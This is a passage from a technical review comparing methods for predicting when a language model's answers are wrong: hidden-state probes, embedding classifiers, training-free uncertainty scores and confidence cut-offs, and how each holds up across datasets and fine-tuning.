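$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

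where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. A question gets a high score if its hidden state lies towards the "right" end of this line. They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions that they kept out of the main experiment.

One baseline was an *assessor*, a logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings of the questions, trained on the same TriviaQA labels. It had the same design as Nguyen's classifier. The other was the model's own estimate, requested before it answered, of the percentage chance that it would be right. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

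| Test set | Assessor | Stated percentage | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor slightly outperforms the probe on the training distribution, but the probe does better on every new dataset except GSM8K. Two individual models are exceptions. The assessor beat Qwen 2.5 7B's probe on the medals dataset, 0.622 to 0.586, and Llama 3.3 70B's stated percentages beat its probe on arithmetic, 0.913 to 0.835.

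These baselines were easy to beat. Llama 3.1 8B's stated percentages were at chance on four of the six datasets, and Cencerrado and colleagues didn't include log-probability. Nguyen's log-probability figures for TriviaQA, the dataset the probe was trained on, allow a rough comparison. Log-probability scored higher than the probe for Qwen (0.828 against 0.758) and lower for Mistral (0.717 against 0.796), but the two papers used different prompts and samples of questions. There is no such comparison for the new datasets, where it would matter most.

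Part of the probe's success may also come from "I don't know" replies, which some models gave to some questions. Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, and the replies clustered at the low end of the probe's scores. An operator could find them without a detector by reading the answers.

### Why transfer to GSM8K failed

Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, but it did very well on arithmetic problems such as 531 × 955. This makes doubtful, as stated, their suggestion that models represent success at recalling facts and success at arithmetic in separate directions. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia predictor had shown the same split between arithmetic and word problems. Calculation is evidently not the obstacle. Unlike trivia and arithmetic problems, word problems require the model to work out which steps to take.

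The prompt may have made this worse. Its examples gave only the final number, and the models got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. The result is weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning.

A pre-answer probe can predict success in mathematics if it is trained on mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on three sets of maths problems, including GSM8K. The probes' average AUROC was about 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem. The failure on GSM8K is therefore at least partly a failure to transfer. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test their probes across domains.

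### The input or the supervision

Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the probe's advantage to its input, but their comparison also changes the type of classifier. The assessor can fit a weight to each of 3,072 embedding dimensions, while the probe's direction depends only on two averages. A less flexible method may transfer better regardless of its input. When they replaced the assessor's logistic regression with more flexible boosted decision trees, the assessor for every model improved on TriviaQA and got worse on all three factual datasets.

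In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predicted the errors of Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets outside the training set. They kept the classifier linear and changed only its input.

| Input to the linear classifier | Magpie (general instructions) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from Longformer, a separate text encoder | 0.66 | 0.43 |
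| Llama's input embeddings, before its first layer | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Llama's hidden states | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Hidden states were clearly the best input. The shift was mild, though, because the training mixture contained other general instructions and other maths problems.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states predict a model's errors because they reveal what the model knows about itself. It compared predictions of each model's success from its own hidden states with predictions from those of other models that had read the same question. Over whole test sets, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on one model could predict the other's success by proxy. On the remaining factual questions, a model's own states usually had an advantage.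 When the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC in eleven of twelve cases, and absent for the largest model on one dataset. In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage.

Much of what a hidden state adds seems to be a better description of the question, covering both its topic and what a model must do to answer it. Torti and colleagues replaced question embeddings with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the models that the router could choose. The squared error in predicting those models' success on held-out benchmarks still fell, by 14% in one collection and 22% in the other.

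Even with a better input, a predictor with fitted weights can perform worse when the data change. In Seo and colleagues' test on ParaRel, a probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the subjects changed. Jafar and colleagues found smaller drops for pre-answer probes, from 0.62 to 0.56 between medical collections and from 0.76 to 0.71 between reading collections. A probe that Wu and colleagues trained only on general instructions performed at chance on MMLU-Pro.

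Seo and colleagues also tested a score that needs almost no training, the average of the model's highest probabilities for the first token of its answer. They used labels only to choose how many probabilities to average and where to set the cut-off. With an ordinary prompt, the method scored 0.60 on new subjects, even worse than the probe. Telling the model to answer in one word raised this to 0.73, better than the probe. With the one-word prompt, the method beat the probe on two of the three datasets that they divided by subject, with both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

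Nguyen's result is therefore good evidence against using question embeddings as an input, but it does not justify the paper's broader contrast between supervised and training-free scores, because the classifier and log-probability differ both in whether they use labels and in whether they use anything from the answering model. Wu and colleagues changed only the input and recovered part of the loss. The rest depends on how closely the training questions resemble the new ones and on how good the training-free alternative is. Wu and colleagues' hidden-state router averaged 0.65 on new datasets in their main comparison, against 0.55 for semantic entropy and about 0.50 for three scores based on token probabilities.

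### The price of waiting for an answer

Log-probability is available only after the small model has finished its answer, and the system throws that answer away whenever it passes the question on. Suppose the small model costs $s$ per question, the large model costs $b$, and the router sends a share $e$ of questions to the large one. Ignoring the cost of the score itself, the average cost per question is

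$$(1-e)\,s + e\,b \ \text{ for a question-only score}, \qquad s + e\,b \ \text{ for log-probability}.$$

The difference is $e\,s$, which is small if the small model is cheap. The delay can matter more. In Nguyen's tests, generating an answer took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds, self-assessment took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and the embedding classifier took less than a millisecond.

Waiting for a small model's answer before deciding whether to use the large model gains little on MMLU-Pro. The small models averaged 35.8% accuracy and the large model 78.7%. Sending the large model the 40% of questions whose answers had the lowest log-probability raised overall accuracy to 55.8%, compared with an expected 53.0% for a random 40%. Log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.68, therefore gained less than three percentage points over random selection. Nguyen accepts that a trained classifier can be justified if the questions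 are known and stable and the decision has to come before the answer.

A pre-answer score is more useful when choosing among several models, because log-probability would require every model to answer first. Lugoloobi and colleagues routed maths problems among five options, three of which were GPT-OSS-20B at different levels of reasoning effort. Routing with their probes matched the best option's 92% accuracy on MATH at about 70% lower cost.

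Longer reasoning wastes more compute on each discarded answer, but also makes success harder to predict in advance. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, the linear probe's AUROC on maths problems fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network on the same hidden states still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information about success remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

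## When training-free scores fail

In the ProbeDrift results for Llama-3.1-8B's short answers, MSP has a PRR of 0.57 in all five columns, while the PRR of every trained method changes from column to column. The columns differ only in the data used to train the estimators, and MSP has no training data, so its constant PRR is not evidence that it withstands distribution shift. Random scores assigned once to the answers would also have the same PRR in every column.

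We have to change the test set to find out whether MSP is robust. The change can make a large difference, as MSP's near-zero average on long answers shows.

### Nine scores on six datasets

Stacey and colleagues tried eight other training-free scores on the same answers. The table gives PRR for Llama-3.1-8B, with the average answer length in words after each dataset's name. Lexical similarity measures agreement between samples by word overlap. The three scores below it also measure agreement, but they use a smaller model to judge whether one sample implies another. The two versions of SAR weight the model's probabilities by relevance.

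| Score | SciQ (1.5) | CoQA (2.5) | TriviaQA (2.3) | XSum (20.9) | CNN/DailyMail (54.4) | PubMedQA (37.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 | −0.13 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Perplexity | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Degree matrix | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
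| Eccentricity | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Sentence-level SAR | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.73 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

Even among short answers, performance often depends more on the dataset than on the score. All nine scores do better on TriviaQA than on CoQA, by 0.12 to 0.31, while the best and worst scores on CoQA are only 0.05 apart. Drawing extra samples helps little. Sentence-level SAR averages 0.58 on the three short-answer datasets, against 0.57 for MSP, and with Gemma-2-9B, MSP does better, at 0.64 against 0.62.

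The exception is perplexity on SciQ, which scores 0.20, compared with 0.58 for MSP. The gap is similar for Gemma, at 0.18 against 0.61. The two scores differ only in how they treat length, so a likely reason is that longer answers to SciQ questions are more often wrong. If so, part of MSP's success there comes from answer length, which may not predict errors on other questions.

On long answers, every score is close to chance on average. The highest single result is 0.24, from perplexity on CNN/DailyMail, but perplexity gets 0.01 on that dataset with Gemma.

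### Why long answers are harder

Differences in length can hide the effect of a doubtful fact on MSP. Suppose a model gives each ordinary word of a summary a probability of 0.9 and a doubtful name 0.5. Replacing an ordinary word with the doubtful name multiplies the sequence probability by 0.56. Adding five ordinary words multiplies it by 0.59, so five extra words lower the score almost as much as the doubtful name does.

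Perplexity has the opposite weakness because it averages over every word, so a single doubtful word has less effect in a longer answer. The doubtful name raises perplexity from 1.11 to 1.49 in a two-word answer but only to 1.13 in a 37-word answer.

*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes two translations from Estonian that professional translators rated 62 and 1 out of 100. Their average token log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the far worse translation scored slightly higher. Its function words were very probable and its content words improbable, and averaging hid the difference. The spread of the token log-probabilities would separate these two translations, but over the whole Estonian test set it correlated slightly less with human ratings (0.471) than the average did (0.486).

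Sampling several answers accounts for some of the variation in phrasing. But a long answer usually makes several claims, and two summaries that disagree about one date still look similar when compared as whole texts. Sampling also cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, whatever the answer's length.

Errors in AlignScore, the metric used to grade these answers, may explain some of the failures. One of the ProbeDrift researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets by hand, without seeing the metric's scores. AlignScore agreed with the researcher on about 92% of the pairs from SciQ and TriviaQA but only about 66% of those from XSum, where chance agreement is 50%. With so few pairs, the XSum figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 78%. GPT-5's grades agreed with the researcher on about 76% of the XSum pairs.

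Noise in the quality metric would pull PRR towards zero, not below it. MSP is below zero on XSum with both models, and on PubMedQA with Gemma it reaches −0.21, while perplexity gets 0.20 on the same answers. AlignScore gives low scores to bare yes/no answers, which could explain the PubMedQA result if Gemma, like Llama, gives some of them, because a one-word answer has a high sequence probability. The XSum results are harder to attribute to a flaw in the metric. A probe trained on XSum's own AlignScore scores reaches 0.32 there, so the scores are partly predictable, though some of what the probe predicts may be the metric's own biases.

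### Questions about things that do not exist

One proposal is to choose the score by how familiar the questions are. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods on answers from Llama-2-7b-chat in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*. They concluded that scores based on token probabilities do best in distribution, while density-based scores and P(True) do best out of distribution.

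Wang and colleagues use "out of distribution" to describe one dataset, ALCUNA, which asks about artificial entities made from the attributes of real ones. A typical question asks for the latitude of the habitat of "Cliteulata". These questions are outside the answering model's training data, whereas in ProbeDrift the term means outside the estimator's training data. The prompt doesn't describe the entity, so the model can only guess or reply "I don't know", which Wang and colleagues counted as the best possible answer.

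Their ranking relies on marks from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. They also report PRR using marks from Vicuna, a similarly sized model, and from students who marked a sample of 600 answers.

| Score | CoQA, Gemma's marks | ALCUNA, Gemma's marks | ALCUNA, Vicuna's marks | ALCUNA, human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.280 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.512 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.419 | −0.131 | −0.163 | 0.711 |
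| Semantic entropy | 0.285 | 0.313 | −0.499 | 0.647 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.139 | 0.414 | 0.479 | 0.334 |
| Robust density estimation | −0.046 | −0.085 | 0.121 | 0.395 |
| P(True) | 0.136 | −0.032 | −0.752 | 0.334 |

The results for Gemma support only part of the conclusion. Mahalanobis distance ranks first among the twelve methods on ALCUNA, but the other density score has a negative PRR. P(True) does worse on ALCUNA than on CoQA, and its rank rises from tenth to sixth only because several other scores fall further.

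The ranking reverses when humans mark the answers. Mean token entropy comes first, and the density scores and P(True) are among the bottom four. Wang and colleagues preferred Gemma as a judge because its marks seemed close to the human ones, but on this dataset MSP is better than chance under only one of the two sets of marks. The human marks deserve more weight, and they suggest that token probabilities rank answers well on questions the model can't have seen. But the test may have been easy, because "I don't know" earned full marks and is a stock phrase that a model can write with high probability, while an invented latitude is improbable and wrong.

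### A different model or a different instruction

A training-free score still depends on the answering model's weights, which developers often change. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026) fine-tuned six models of up to 14 billion parameters on translation, reading comprehension and maths problems, and measured twelve confidence scores before and after. PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and rose in the other 104.

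The even split is partly an artefact. Some of the twelve scores are high when the model is confident and others, such as entropy, are high when it is unsure. Flores and colleagues did not reverse the second kind before computing PRR, so a gain in token probability often appears again as a loss in token entropy. For BART, a small older model, training beyond the first pass through the data changed PRR on translations by +0.131 for token probability and −0.132 for token entropy. The counts therefore can't show whether fine-tuning usually helps or harms. Fine-tuning does make a difference, since 90 of the 216 changes were statistically significant, and a single further pass could lower PRR by as much as 0.29.

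Fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of whatever the model writes. In one example, a model asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place said yes, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it wrongly said no, with a confidence of 0.70. Flores and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B after one pass over SQuAD and after full training. By the end, 51% of its answers had gained confidence and lost quality, and 12% had done the reverse. Other models changed less, and on translation Flan-T5 mostly improved while losing confidence.

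Flores and colleagues found that the gains in confidence were uneven, so the ranking changed too. For some models and tasks, confidence was slightly higher on questions that resembled the fine-tuning data. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA and used average token probability to identify correct answers. AUROC fell from 0.687 to 0.553 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and rose from 0.399 to 0.517 for Gemma-2-9B, leaving both close to chance.

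The wording of a prompt can also make these scores less reliable. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) added a line to the prompt telling Llama-3-8B to be confident and avoid hesitation, and used an automated search to find a similar line for GPT-4o-mini. PRR fell on several datasets, most of all for probability-based scores on GPT-4o-mini, while scores that compare samples were less affected. Typing errors and earlier chat messages had little effect on most methods. A company that tells its assistant to sound confident may therefore make the assistant's errors harder to detect with these scores.

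### From a score to a cut-off

A deployed system needs a score that ranks answers correctly and a cut-off below which it withholds an answer. A fixed cut-off protects users in a new domain only if scores there fall when answers get worse.

An early experiment suggested that a training-free score might barely change on unfamiliar text. Fomicheva and colleagues took the 500 Wikipedia sentences that were furthest from their Estonian–English system's training data. The translations had an average log-probability of −0.445, compared with −0.440 on familiar text, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.641 instead of 0.644. The gap was clearer with Monte Carlo dropout, at −0.685 against −0.592, when they switched off random parts of the network and averaged over 30 runs. They didn't compare the quality of the two sets of translations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ordinary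 score missed a drop in quality. Within a domain, that score could still rank translations, with a correlation of 0.486 with translation quality.

A hypothetical operator sets a fixed MSP cut-off using 1,000 marked answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and wants at most 10% of the answers shown to users to be wrong. A cut-off of 0.6 passes 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which meets the target exactly. The operator then uses the same cut-off in two new domains. In the first, the questions are harder, but right and wrong answers each keep the same spread of scores. In the second, the questions are no harder, but the model begins every answer with three extra words, each with a probability of 0.8.

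| | Home domain | Harder questions | Three extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Right answers shown | 720 | 360 | 0 |
| Wrong answers shown | 80 | 240 | 0 |
| Errors among answers shown | 10% | 40% | none shown |

AUROC is identical in all three columns. With the harder questions, the error rate among the answers shown to users quadruples because fewer of the model's answers are right. To get back to 10%, the operator would need a cut-off that passes right answers at 13.5 times the rate of wrong ones, up from 2.25 times now. The score may not separate right from wrong answers well enough for any cut-off to do that. In the last column, the extra words multiply every score by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so no answer can reach the 0.6 cut-off and users see nothing.

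Bakman and colleagues used 500 labelled answers to choose cut-offs that should flag a given share of the wrong answers, then checked what share of the wrong answers the cut-offs flagged among 1,000 TriviaQA answers. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual shares for Llama-3-8B, over all targets from 0 to 1. Natural Questions is another set of factual questions, and GSM8K is the set of maths problems.

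| Score | Cut-off chosen on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| SAPLMA (supervised) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

When its cut-off is set on GSM8K, P(True) misses its target by about 25 percentage points on average, which is worse than the supervised probe. Semantic entropy and eccentricity are much steadier. The results also depend on the answering model. On GPT-4o-mini, average log-probability missed its target by no more with cut-offs from the other two datasets than with one from TriviaQA.

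The gaps in the table must come from wrong answers receiving different scores in different domains, so they leave out the added harm from any drop in accuracy. In the hypothetical domain with harder questions, the error rate rises from 10% to 40%. This measure would show no problem there, because the cut-off still flags 60% of the wrong answers, as it did in the original domain.

An operator without labels can still withhold a fixed share of answers, such as the lowest-scoring fifth. This keeps the operator's workload constant, but the error rate can still vary. With the harder questions, the operator would show 800 answers when only 400 are right. To promise users a particular error rate, the operator needs some labeled answers from the new domain, though far fewer to reset one cut-off than to train a probe. Choosing the score also requires labeled answers, because an operator could not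 have known from the unlabeled SciQ answers to prefer MSP to perplexity.

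## Whether training on more varied data helps

Training-free scores do little to help an operator rank long answers, and a trained estimator helps only if it works on questions unlike those in its training set. The usual proposal is to train on answers from many domains. Cues specific to one dataset should then fail on the others, so the estimator has to rely on a signal of correctness that holds across domains. This can work only if the model has such a signal and the estimator learns to detect it.

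### A calibrator with some data from elsewhere

The idea of training on more varied data predates chat models. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a BERT model on SQuAD to answer questions by selecting a span of a supplied passage. They then trained a random forest, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs are the passage length, the answer length and the BERT model's five highest answer probabilities.

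Half of the calibrator's 3,200 training examples came from SQuAD and half from one other dataset. The test set was an equal mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the two non-SQuAD datasets from a group of five. Coverage is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping a given share of its answers right.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
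|---|---|---|
| Highest answer probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the other dataset used to train the answering model | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Both calibrators were trained on the same number of examples, so the 2.4-point difference between them at 80% accuracy comes from the variety of the training data. Training a calibrator on SQuAD alone gained 5.4 points over the raw probability. Averaging over dropout runs, which needs no correctness labels, did slightly better than either calibrator but took 30 times as much computation.

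The calibrator mostly corrected a mismatch between domains. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. Lowering confidence on unfamiliar questions therefore improves the ranking of answers in a mixed test set, much as recognising the task did on RAGTruth. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator's lead over the raw probability almost disappeared. Without passage length as an input, which differs greatly between the datasets, the calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%.

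Training on more varied data is useful to an operator who receives familiar and unfamiliar questions together, but much less useful to one who has moved to a new domain altogether. The choice of extra data also mattered. Training on TriviaQA helped with SearchQA and vice versa; both take their passages from web snippets. HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions, gained little from any other dataset.

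### Forty-one training datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* used much more varied training data. It trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks: short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. The answering model was LLaMA2-7b-chat.

The researchers trained a small probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and kept the heads that did best on each validation set, usually one or two per set. They then fitted a final linear probe to the combined outputs of these heads, using either logistic regression or the difference between the average "right" and "wrong" inputs, as Cencerrado and colleagues later did. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing scores 50%.

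| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Asking the model | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 | 63.3 | not reported |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| The same, plus the test dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

The two baselines on the right also use a few labelled examples in their prompts, so their scores change from row to row. The logistic regression trained and tested on TruthfulQA scored 82.3%.

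The variety of training data seems to matter more than the amount. Accuracy rose as the researchers added training tasks, while ten examples from each dataset (a few hundred in total) did about as well as 800 from each (more than 30,000). But logistic regression still gained 7.7 points when the researchers added the test dataset to the training mixture. The lead over the baselines also varied by model, with the difference of averages beating the better baseline by 12.8 points on Mistral-7B but by only 1.2 on LLaMA2-13b-chat.

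These probes judged supplied answers rather than the model's own mistakes. The wrong answers were false options from multiple-choice datasets or falsehoods written by GPT models, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising GPT's style. After training on CNN/DailyMail, a fully fine-tuned model distinguished right from wrong summaries in that dataset 99.4% of the time, which more plausibly reflects a difference in style than in truth. Training on more datasets won't remove such a shortcut when many of them share it.

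But style can't explain the whole result. On the three sentence-completion datasets, which already include wrong endings, the difference of averages scored 67.9%, compared with 59.6% for the better baseline.

### Pooling medical datasets

Jafar and colleagues tested whether pooling datasets helps their pre-answer probes predict Gemma-3-4B's own mistakes. They used one collection of nine medical datasets and another of five datasets in which the model answers from a supplied passage. Probes trained on a single dataset had lost AUROC when tested on other datasets (from 0.624 to 0.558 on the medical ones). To see whether pooling would recover this loss, they held out one dataset at a time and trained on all the others in the same collection.

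| Training data and features | Medical | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| One other dataset, all 2,560 features | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets, all features | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| All other datasets, 250 random features | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| All other datasets, 250 features with the strongest overall separation | 0.657 | 0.807 |
| All other datasets, 250 features with the steadiest separation | 0.689 | 0.780 |
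| The test dataset itself, all features | 0.637 | 0.759 |

With all features, a probe trained on pooled datasets performs about as well as one trained on the test dataset. The Target Drop on the medical datasets is 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.077. But the target-trained probe is a weak baseline, because it had only about 420 labelled answers to learn from, and in three of the medical datasets fewer than one answer in twelve was wrong. On iCliniq, a set of online consultations with eight errors in its test set, the target-trained probe scored 0.479 and the pooled probe scored 0.833. The pooled medical probe also had about eight times as many labels as a probe trained on one dataset, so its gain over that probe isn't due to variety alone.

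The larger gain came from using fewer features. "Steadiest separation" means that a feature distinguishes right from wrong answers about equally well in every training dataset. For feature $j$, let $F_e(j)$ be the strength of that separation in dataset $e$. The score is its average over datasets divided by its standard deviation:

$$\text{Stable}(j) = \frac{\text{mean}_e\,F_e(j)}{\text{sd}_e\,F_e(j)}.$$

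Ten random choices of 250 features averaged only 0.012 less than the selected features, well within the uncertainty, so there is little evidence that the selection finds a general signal. $F$ also ignores direction, so a high value of a feature can indicate a correct answer in one dataset and a wrong one in another. Only 10.7% of the selected medical features had the same direction in all eight training datasets. A version of the score that accounts for direction raised this to 58%, but its AUROC was 0.677, no better than that of random features.

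Jafar and colleagues also tried a training method designed to find signals that hold across datasets. Risk extrapolation adds a penalty when the loss $L_e$ differs between the $M$ training datasets:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_e L_e + \beta\,\text{Var}_e(L_e).$$

With the $\beta$ penalty, the procedure scored 0.669 on the medical datasets, against 0.627 for the ordinary pooled probe. With only the penalty removed ($\beta = 0$), it scored 0.691. The improvement over the pooled probe evidently came from the procedure's gradient clipping and early stopping, which limited overfitting. A heavier penalty on large weights might have had the same effect with all 2,560 features, since tuning selected the heaviest available penalty for every full-feature probe.

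Using unlabelled questions from the new domain gave mixed results. Jafar and colleagues rescaled the training features so that their variances and correlations matched those of about 97 new prompts. This raised one medical probe's score from 0.657 to 0.691, mostly because of a jump on one dataset with eight test errors, and lowered the corresponding reading probe's score from 0.807 to 0.793.

Probes failed to transfer between the two collections. Those trained on all nine medical datasets averaged 0.500 on the reading datasets, and those trained on all five reading datasets averaged 0.489 on the medical ones. The collections differ in the supplied passage, the subject and the grading rule, so the cause of the failure is uncertain. Each training mixture covered only one kind of task, so these results test the effect of variety within a task. None of the comparisons includes a training-free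 score.

### Changing what the probe has to predict

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, kept a single training dataset and changed the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after a question and the model's answer, and trained a probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict on the answer.

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
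|---|---|---|
| Right | True | agrees |
| Right | False | disagrees |
| Wrong | True | disagrees |
| Wrong | False | agrees |

With equal numbers of all four, neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the label. A small neural network trained on TriviaQA this way beat one trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels in five of six tests on new datasets. PopQA asks about obscure entities. The table gives AUROC.

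| Model | Test set | Balanced labels | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.732 | 0.615 |
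| Qwen-2.5-3b | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

Bhandari and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the removal of shortcuts in the answer, but balancing doesn't fully remove them. If 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong, an ordinary probe can be right 70% of the time by using length. On the balanced data, length alone is useless, but the rule "short and True, or long and False" is still right 70% of the time. A neural network can easily learn such combinations, and the networks did better than the linear probes in most of these tests.

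The two probes also read different tokens. The balanced one reads the hidden state at "True" or "False", where the model may already have compared the verdict with the answer. That could explain the gain even if balancing had no effect, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge they haven't separated the effect of the token from that of balancing. They compare their probe with other probes but not with P(True), the training-free score it most resembles.

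They also measured how much of the hidden state is needed for transfer. On Gemma, they kept only the directions along which the training states vary most. With 64 of 2,304 directions, AUROC fell only slightly on TriviaQA and HaluEval, to 0.719 and 0.732, but dropped to 0.585 on PopQA. With 256 directions, AUROC on PopQA did not fall. Cutting features helped Jafar and colleagues, but cutting too many can therefore hurt transfer, and a test on the training dataset shows little of the loss.

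### Learning from several models' records

Training data can also vary in which models produced the answers. Xiao and colleagues trained their generalized correctness model on eight models' answers to the same MMLU questions. It worked well on models outside that group, with an AUROC of 0.876 on Phi-3-mini's answers and 0.877 on Qwen3-32B's. Versions trained only on answers from the model being tested had AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.876. However, each of those versions was trained on about 10,000 graded answers, while the generalized model had eight times as many.

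For a new dataset, they tested the MMLU-trained predictor on TriviaQA.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Correctness model trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Generalized correctness model trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |

The ranking transferred without loss and beat a training-free score, but the probabilities needed recalibrating on some TriviaQA labels. Nguyen's classifier, which used question embeddings, had performed almost at chance under a very similar shift, from MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA.

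The difference probably arises because the generalized model receives the answer as input and can check it against what it has learned. On MMLU, adding the answering model's chosen option to the question raised the generalized model's accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for predictors trained on a single model. Hiding the answering model's name only lowered the generalized model's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The advantage from checking answers should carry over to other datasets, but it disappears on facts the predictor hasn't learned.

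It is unclear how much the variety of models contributed to the transfer, because the comparison does not include a predictor trained on one model's MMLU answers and tested on TriviaQA. Such a predictor might have transferred just as well.

### One signal or several

Researchers disagree about whether better training data would help probes find a general signal. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the hidden state contains both general and domain-specific directions, and a probe trained on one domain learns a mix of them. Evidence from removing directions one group at a time supports this, as does a result about the angles between probes, which earlier work had taken as a sign of separate signals.

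The paper compares two probes' weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, with a similarity that takes account of how the test hidden states actually vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test states. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. Suppose the states have a variance of 9 along one dimension and 0.25 along another, and the probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But their similarity under this formula is (9 − 0.25) / (9 + 0.25), or 0.95, and they rank answers almost identically.

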